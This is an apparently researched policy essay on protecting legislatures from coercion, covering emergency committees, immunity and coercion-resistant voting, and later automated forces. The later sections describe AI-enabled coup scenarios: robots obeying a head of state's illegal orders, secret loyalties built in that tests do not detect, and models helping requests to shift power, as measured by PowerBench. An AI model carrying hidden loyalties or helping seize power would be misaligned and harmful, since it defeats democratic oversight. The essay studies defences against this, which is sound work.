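### Germany's Joint Committee

In 1968, West Germany added Article 53a to the Basic Law, creating a smaller reserve body called the Joint Committee. It has 48 members. The Bundestag's party groups supply 32 in proportion to their size, and each of the 16 states sends one member of the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments. The states cannot instruct their members how to vote, and government ministers cannot take any of the Bundestag's 32 seats on the committee.

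The committee can take over only in a state of defence, meaning that an armed attack on Germany has begun or is imminent. The Bundestag normally declares this state, with the Bundesrat's consent. If the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, the committee may declare it instead. If the committee then decides in a further vote that the Bundestag is still unable to meet, it can exercise the powers of both chambers.

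Both votes need two thirds of the votes cast and the support of at least 25 members, a majority of the committee's full membership. An attacker who arrested 24 members would leave one too few for either vote to succeed. But a government that wanted to misuse the committee would need to win over far fewer people than in the Bundestag, where a majority is 316 of the 630 members.

The Basic Law therefore bars the committee from changing or suspending the constitution, so it could not pass anything like the act of 1933. The Bundestag can later repeal the committee's laws with the Bundesrat's consent. Politicians rehearsed an early version in a bunker near Bonn in 1966, but the committee has never had to replace parliament.

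The committee offers little protection against a coup from within, because it can replace the Bundestag only in a state of defence, which lawyers generally understand to mean an attack from outside. If a chancellor surrounded the Bundestag with German soldiers, the committee would have no power to take its place.

### Immunity from arrest

Parliamentary immunity is meant to prevent legislators from being excluded by arrest. It gives a police officer a simple legal reason to refuse an order to arrest one, since the officer does not have to judge whether the charge is true.

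France's constitution of 1848 made members inviolable and treated any attempt by the president to stop them from meeting as high treason. According to Anceau, on the night before the coup the Paris police chief received the city's 48 police commissioners one by one and ordered the arrests, on the pretext of a conspiracy. Each had to decide without knowing what the others had done. Only one refused, and he was locked up immediately.

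A majority can also remove immunity lawfully. In May 2016 the Turkish parliament voted to lift it for about 150 legislators who faced criminal cases, including most legislators from the HDP, a pro-Kurdish opposition party. Police arrested the party's two leaders and several colleagues that November. About a dozen HDP legislators were in prison in January 2017, when parliament approved constitutional amendments that greatly increased the president's powers.

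Those amendments received 339 votes in the 550-seat legislature. They needed 330 regardless of attendance, so the arrests did not lower the threshold. The arrests silenced some of the amendments' opponents during the debate and the referendum campaign that followed.

Immunity therefore works best alongside a voting threshold based on the full membership, which gives a government seeking a yes vote less reason to arrest anyone. Neither rule protects members who attend but are afraid to vote no, as happened in Busan in 1952. The threshold also helped President Yoon in 2024, when he wanted a vote to fail.

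### South Korea's new rule on entry

South Korea's National Assembly changed the martial law rules on 3 July 2025, seven months after soldiers broke into its building. Nobody may now prevent members from entering the Assembly, and soldiers and police may not enter without the Speaker's prior approval (The Star, *South Korea's parliament passes revision to rules governing martial law*, 2025).

President Yoon's operation was already illegal, but the courts had to infer that from his purpose, which many officers said they had not known. The new rule is easier for officers and soldiers to apply on the spot, because they can recognise an order to enter as unlawful if they know only that the Speaker has not approved it.

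The rule makes the Speaker an even better target than in 2024, when Yoon's arrest teams were already looking for him. If soldiers detain the Speaker before the operation begins, they might claim to have approval or force the Speaker to give it. The rule also doesn't protect members whom police arrest before they reach the building.

The change is untested because no president has declared martial law since. It will matter most if officers are undecided, as many were in December 2024, and least if a commander has already chosen people who will ignore it.

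### Meeting and voting from elsewhere

Remote voting allows legislators to vote when they cannot reach the building. With it, South Korea's legislators would not have had to climb the fences around the Assembly, and police could not have stopped the vote by surrounding it.

Remote voting works in ordinary emergencies. Brazil's Senate held its first remote vote on 20 March 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and many other chambers soon followed. But the pandemic did not test whether remote voting would work if an armed force cut telephone lines or arrested the presiding officer.

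Myanmar's legislators met remotely under much worse conditions. On 1 February 2021, hours before a newly elected parliament was due to sit, the army detained the country's leaders and disrupted communications. A few days later, about 300 elected members met by video and created a committee to exercise parliament's authority. The army could not prevent the meeting, but it kept control of the capital and most of the state, and the members had no means of making it obey.

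Remote voting also makes intimidation easier to hide. Soldiers who threaten a member in the chamber do so in front of colleagues and perhaps cameras. At the member's home, a soldier can stand behind the laptop, out of the camera's view, or hold the member's family in another room. An identity check would confirm who voted but would not show whether they were coerced.

### How a false credential would work

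Cryptographers have designed voting systems for people whom someone may be watching. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed the best-known one in 2005, for public elections. In a legislature it could work like this:

1. Well before any crisis, each member privately receives a credential, which is a long secret number. The system publishes an encrypted copy of every credential.
2. A member under threat makes up a false credential, which looks exactly like a real one.
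3. When soldiers demand a yes vote, the member casts it with the false credential, or hands the number over and lets them vote. The system accepts the ballot without any warning.
4. Once alone, the member votes no with the real credential.
5. After voting closes, several independent authorities shuffle the encrypted ballots. They test each ballot's credential against the shuffled list without decrypting either, discard the false ones, and count the rest.

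The authorities publish mathematical proofs that they counted correctly. Because the ballots are shuffled, the soldiers cannot find out whether the one they watched was discarded. The tests in the original design compare every ballot with every other, which takes a lot of computing in a national election but would take little in a chamber of 300.

The member still needs a few minutes alone before the vote closes. A commander who suspects a trick can hold members until then, which in effect excludes them from the vote. The system also fails if the commander has spied on the distribution of credentials, infected members' devices or taken control of enough of the counting authorities.

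The vote total can also show a commander how many of the members he threatened deceived him. Suppose 100 members of a 300-seat chamber support a bill, and soldiers threaten another 100 to make them vote yes. The commander expects 200 yes votes. If his supporters were loyal and the count is 140, he knows that 60 of the threatened members deceived him, but not which 60. If the count is 100, he knows that all of them did. As with any secret ballot, he can also threaten the whole chamber.

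No legislature is known to use such a system. The main obstacle is that it cannot be combined with public voting. A false credential protects a member only because nobody, including constituents, can prove how the member voted. Publishing members' votes later would not help, because those who made the threats might still be in power.

A legislature could limit encrypted voting to votes on emergency powers, but those are among the votes for which constituents most need to know who gave in to coercion. An encrypted vote would also be easier to dispute. In Seoul, soldiers and the public could follow the vote on live broadcasts. A president could call an encrypted tally a forgery, and few officers could check the proof before deciding whom to obey.

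## Could automated forces intimidate the legislature that controls them?

No legislature appears to have a veto specifically over the use of automated forces, though some have general powers over military action that would probably cover it. In the United States, which has detailed public rules on autonomous weapons, executive officials approve the weapons, and Congress hears about some of their decisions afterwards.

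### Who approves autonomous weapons now

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), explains that nobody has to control the weapon by hand. A commander can assess the area, decide to deploy the weapon and leave it to operate alone.

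Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. All of these officials belong to the executive or the armed forces.

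Congress has used each of the last three annual defence acts to demand more information. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and give written notice within 30 days of granting a waiver. Basumallik and colleagues describe no step that requires Congress's consent. A notice due within 30 days would not help in a crisis that lasts one night, as the one in Seoul did.

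In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump told the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if the revision cut testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The letter could not stop the revision.

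Both chambers have drafted stricter rules for the 2027 defence act, but these are still proposals. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate committee's text would require that operators can supervise and stop a system, and that the system records how it selected targets. It would also write the existing approval process into law. The House text leaves more to the Pentagon, but would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force.

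The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the Senate had not taken up its own version by mid-November, and both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts a compromise first. As described there, neither bill would give Congress a vote on whether a particular force may act.

### Existing votes on the use of force

Article 87a of Germany's Basic Law already provides for a stop vote. The government may use the army inside the country against organised, armed insurgents if the police cannot cope, but it must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it. Armed missions abroad need the Bundestag's prior authorisation except in an emergency, and the Bundestag can withdraw its consent later. These rules apply to the armed forces as a whole, so they would presumably cover robots as well as soldiers.

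The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires the president to end American involvement in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. Congress can vote to end the involvement sooner, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 it has mostly relied on resolutions that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The law's wording may also exclude some automated operations. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces were in little danger. That argument would be even easier to make about operations carried out by machines. A legislature that wants a veto over automated force should therefore make the veto apply whenever force is used, whatever the risk to the country's own soldiers.

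### How automation could make intimidation easier

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. The paper argues that every ruler so far has needed other people's cooperation, and that advanced AI would remove this need. It argues that machines that replace soldiers could obey one person, who would no longer have to win over an army.

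Military robots can make a coup possible even if nobody was planning one when they were bought. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robots during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders but do not settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders. In another scenario, the people who build the systems give them a secret loyalty that tests do not detect.

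The plotters may need only part of the armed forces. Davidson and his co-authors note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Closing a parliament for a night might take even fewer.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later article, adds that officials can also defeat an order by carrying it out slowly, as some officers did in Seoul. Identical machines would vary much less in how they respond to orders. If an order has to pass through 20 officers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, there is an 88% chance that at least one refuses. If 20 robots run the same software and it has a 10% chance of refusing, they will all refuse or all obey, so the chance of any refusal is 10%. Reliable software could be a better safeguard than the officers. If it refused illegal orders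 95% of the time, there would be a 95% chance that all 20 robots refused.

Automation can also make a threat more believable. In the earlier five-member example, a pivotal member gave in because the penalty of 12 exceeded the loss of 10 from the bill. If the member thinks there is a one in five chance that soldiers will refuse to carry out the punishment, the expected penalty falls to 9.6, and voting no becomes the better choice. Machines that always carried out orders would raise the expected penalty back to 12.

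Anyone who wants to threaten legislators individually needs to know where they are and what they care about. In September 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people, or $125 per person, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. The contract is for detecting possible crime and fraud. Watching 300 legislators closely would cost far more per person, but the total would still be trivial for a government.

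The department that runs the agency has a policy prohibiting improper large-scale monitoring, but the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the policy, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the officer can do so without notifying Congress.

Davidson and his co-authors say the risks they describe depend on AI much more capable than today's. Their main concern is systems that surpass the best human experts and can replace soldiers at every task. Guarding a door is easier, so a threat to a legislature could arrive earlier than the full takeover they describe. But people would still have to charge, repair and transport the machines, and those people could refuse. They would be fewer than the soldiers in an army, though, and a technician at a distant base might not know what the machines were about to do.

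### How automation could make intimidation harder

Developers could also build machines that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that AI agents in government and other high-stakes roles should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when the person they serve orders otherwise. Modern language models can read ordinary legal text, so engineers would not have to translate each law into code.

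If legislators and the president both knew that the machines would refuse an illegal order, the president could not credibly threaten to use them. Forethought supports the idea but lists open questions, including which laws the machines should follow and how they should judge whether an action would probably break one.

A narrow rule may be more dependable than a general duty to obey the law. South Korea now bars soldiers from entering the National Assembly without the Speaker's approval, and a machine could apply that rule using only its location and a signed message from the Speaker. Forethought suggests geofencing, which stops a system from operating in a chosen area. But a geofence around parliament would not protect members at home, and anyone able to edit the map or fake the machine's position could defeat it.

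Buying from several suppliers can lower or raise the risk that machines seal off parliament on an illegal order, depending on how many suppliers' machines it takes. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each one's machines have a one in ten chance of obeying, independently of the others. If closing the building takes all three, the risk is one in a thousand. If one supplier's machines are enough and the others don't intervene, the risk is 27%, nearly three times the risk with a single supplier.

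Using several suppliers therefore protects a legislature only if no single supplier's share of the force is large enough to intimidate it, or if the other suppliers' machines would intervene. The original Forethought paper recommends a related limit, that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The suppliers must also be independent in practice, because machines from different companies may share the same faults if they are built on the same AI model.

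Forethought also proposes complete logs of how governments use AI, with automatic warnings to courts or congressional committees. In Seoul, judges had to reconstruct the president's telephone orders from officers' testimony, and a log would have settled much of the dispute over those orders. But legislators had only about two and a half hours, so a log would have helped them that night only if someone had seen the warning immediately and told them.

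Current American practice is far from this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, questioned officials from ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The Pentagon division that helps staff apply its AI guidelines had filled three of ten authorised posts.

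Another safeguard is to require several people to authorise force together. Suppose five people hold keys and any three can activate the machines. A president who wants to misuse the machines must persuade or threaten three keyholders, but an enemy can make them unusable by killing or capturing three. If activation takes four keys, misuse becomes harder, but an enemy needs to remove only two people. The same trade-off applies when a legislature votes on the use of force, though more people are involved.

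### Prior authorisation or a stop vote

A president who needs the legislature's prior authorisation has an incentive to coerce members into voting yes, as Hitler's government did in 1933. If the legislature can instead vote to stop an action, the president has an incentive to keep it from meeting, as Yoon tried to do in Seoul. The table assumes that both rules require votes from a fixed share of the full membership.

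| | Prior authorisation | Stop vote |
|---|---|---|
| If the legislature cannot meet | Force remains forbidden | Force continues |
| What a coercive president needs | Enough yes votes | Too few votes to stop |
| More useful method | Intimidation | Exclusion |
| Danger if an enemy attacks the legislature | No lawful defence | Defence without oversight |

Unlike soldiers, machines can be made unable to act until the legislature authorises them, so the president could not use them to coerce that vote. The president would need other armed men, such as the party paramilitaries Hitler had, or machines still active under an earlier authorisation or an emergency exception. Authorisations should therefore expire quickly and exclude the area around parliament.

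Members might still fear the force before it could lawfully act. A member who expected the authorisation to pass anyway might vote yes to avoid being on a list of opponents when the machines became active the next day.

Under a stop vote, the machines are already active and could surround the chamber before members arrive. The advantage is that a country under sudden attack would not have to wait for its legislature to assemble.

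A legislature could combine the two rules, so that each authorisation lapsed after 30 days unless members renewed it, and members could also vote to end it earlier. In a chamber of 300, the president would need at least 151 members to attend each renewal, but would want to keep them out at other times. Soldiers who blocked the building would prevent the renewal vote as well as a vote to end the authorisation early. The combination would be much less useful against a president who had frightened most members, because they would vote to renew and be too afraid to end the authorisation early.

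### How many votes should it take to stop?

A lower threshold makes a vote to end an operation harder to block. Suppose all 300 members of a chamber want to end one. If the motion needs 151 votes, soldiers can defeat it by keeping out 150 members, but if it needs 100, they must keep out 201.

More generally, if S members want to stop and stopping requires T votes, a blockade succeeds once it keeps out S − T + 1 of those members.

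| Members who want to stop | Must be kept out if 151 votes are needed | Must be kept out if 100 votes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 201 |
| 190 | 40 | 91 |
| 151 | 1 | 52 |
| 120 | None, the motion fails anyway | 21 |
| 100 | None, the motion fails anyway | 1 |

The row for 190 members matches the number who voted in Seoul. With a threshold of 100 instead of 151, soldiers would have had to keep out 51 more members. The Assembly could also have voted before the 151st member arrived, giving the soldiers less time.

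The last two rows show the drawback of the lower threshold. A hundred members could halt an operation that the other 200 supported, even a defence against an invasion. They could also threaten to halt it unless the majority met an unrelated demand. An invader or armed gang that wanted the force switched off would need to bribe or frighten at most 100 members instead of 151.

A high threshold for prior authorisation has the same cost. If authorising force takes 200 votes, any 101 members can prevent it by refusing.

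The chamber could limit the damage by making any suspension ordered by a minority temporary. For example, 100 votes might suspend an operation for 48 hours, after which it could resume only if 151 members agreed. A president who wanted to continue would have to win over or coerce a majority. The chamber would also need to prevent the same minority from suspending the operation repeatedly.

Alternatively, the lower threshold could apply only to force used inside the country. That is the force most likely to be used against the legislature, and delaying it would usually be less dangerous than delaying force in a war. The president might try to avoid the rule by claiming that domestic opponents were working for a foreign enemy.

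### Would the machines have obeyed the vote of 1933?

Machines built to obey any formally valid vote would have obeyed the Reichstag's vote of 23 March 1933. Requiring yes votes from two thirds of the full membership would not have changed this, because the yes votes exceeded that threshold.

A duty to follow the law would not clearly have helped either. Lawyers still disagreed after the war about why the Enabling Act was invalid. A machine would have had to decide whether to accept the act on the evening of the vote, when most legal opinion would have supported it. If the machine had accepted the act, its duty to follow the law would have included the laws Hitler's cabinet made.

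The developers could instead forbid some actions, such as arresting legislators, regardless of how the legislature voted. That would have protected the opposition in 1933 better than a general duty to follow the law. But a government could also coerce legislators into voting to lift the prohibition. If the developers prevented this by making the prohibition impossible for any later legislature to change, they would take a decision away from elected representatives.

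Another approach is to check the conditions in which members voted. The machines might reject an authorisation if any elected member was in custody, or if armed men who did not answer to the chamber were in the building, both of which were true when the Reichstag voted.

Soldiers were in the National Assembly building in Seoul when members voted to end martial law. A rule that invalidated every vote taken near soldiers would have cancelled that vote and kept martial law in place. Such a rule should therefore apply only to votes that authorise force. Even then, an enemy could block a genuine authorisation by sending a few armed men into the building.

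Current language models tend to side with formal rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received requests for help evading unjust, illegitimate or unfairly applied rules. The models gave practical help in 24.6% of 19,430 tests, compared with 4.2% for a control group of rules. They helped most often when the body that imposed the rule had no right to do so, so they took some account of legitimacy. The experiment did not test whether models would use force to impose a rule, which is different from refusing to help someone evade it.

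### Who would certify the vote?

Someone must tell the automated forces how many members attended and whether they were free to vote no. The presiding officer could do this fastest, but in 1933 that was Göring, who belonged to the government that wanted the Enabling Act and whose count was wrong.

A court would be more independent of the chamber's majority, but it might take weeks, and a government might ignore it. The legislature could instead require opposition party leaders to confirm that their members had voted freely. Each leader would then have a veto and become an obvious target for threats.

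Members could also report duress themselves through a private signal. For example, the machines might ignore an authorisation if 30 members sent the signal. That would avoid relying on a single official, but 30 members who had simply lost the vote could send it too, and soldiers might stop frightened members from sending it.

Software that looked for signs of fear would produce many false alarms, because coerced votes are rare. If 5 of every 1,000 votes were coerced, and the software detected 90% of those but also flagged 1% of free votes, it would flag about 14 votes per 1,000, and roughly 10 of them would be free. An alarm might justify a short delay and a second vote in a safer place, but it would be poor grounds for rejecting the result outright.

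### Who controls the software?

Certification is of little use if the president can change the software afterwards. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system that its personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would make it harder for a company's leaders to keep the hidden control that Davidson and his co-authors fear, but it would increase the executive's power over these systems.

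The memorandum also requires the systems to operate lawfully and makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that accountability therefore rests with the military chain of command, which the president heads, rather than with outside regulators.

AI companies publish rules against some abuses of power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. But a government may not accept a company's limits. In early 2026, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang reports that the Pentagon responded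 with unprecedented coercive action against the company.

A legislature could demand that the machines accept a software update only if both the defence ministry and an officer of the legislature have signed it with separate digital keys. The officer would need experts who could inspect the update, and Forethought notes that legislatures often lack both the access and the skill. The rule would also delay urgent repairs, and the president could threaten the officer or order machines that don't require the second signature.

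### What tests of current models show

The closest available test is PowerBench, a set of requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. Martorell and colleagues gave the requests to 24 language models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones. They used another AI model to label whether each answer was a refusal. On a sample of 60 answers, its labels matched those of the majority of human judges 88% of the time.

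| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Make another party lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from another party | 23.6% |
| Take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| Take power from a society | 41.3% |
| Control requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

The models were much more cautious when a whole society stood to lose power, but on average they still helped in more than half of those cases. Averaged over all types of request, the refusal rate ranged from 1.3% for one model to 35.2% for another, so a government that could choose its supplier could pick a compliant model. The models more often refused requests to take power when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which might matter if one military system passed orders to another.

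A model with a low refusal rate might still refuse to help with a coup, because the requests did not specify any means, and many ways of taking power are lawful, such as winning a promotion. The tests also used single messages with the models' reasoning switched off. A model might respond differently if it could reason first or if a plan developed over several exchanges.

The results are even weaker evidence about military systems. A developer can train a military model differently from its public one, and a drone may use other software. The people in charge can also divide an operation into orders that look harmless. PowerBench uses only explicit requests for help in shifting power, but a drone outside a parliament might receive only an order to let nobody through a gate.
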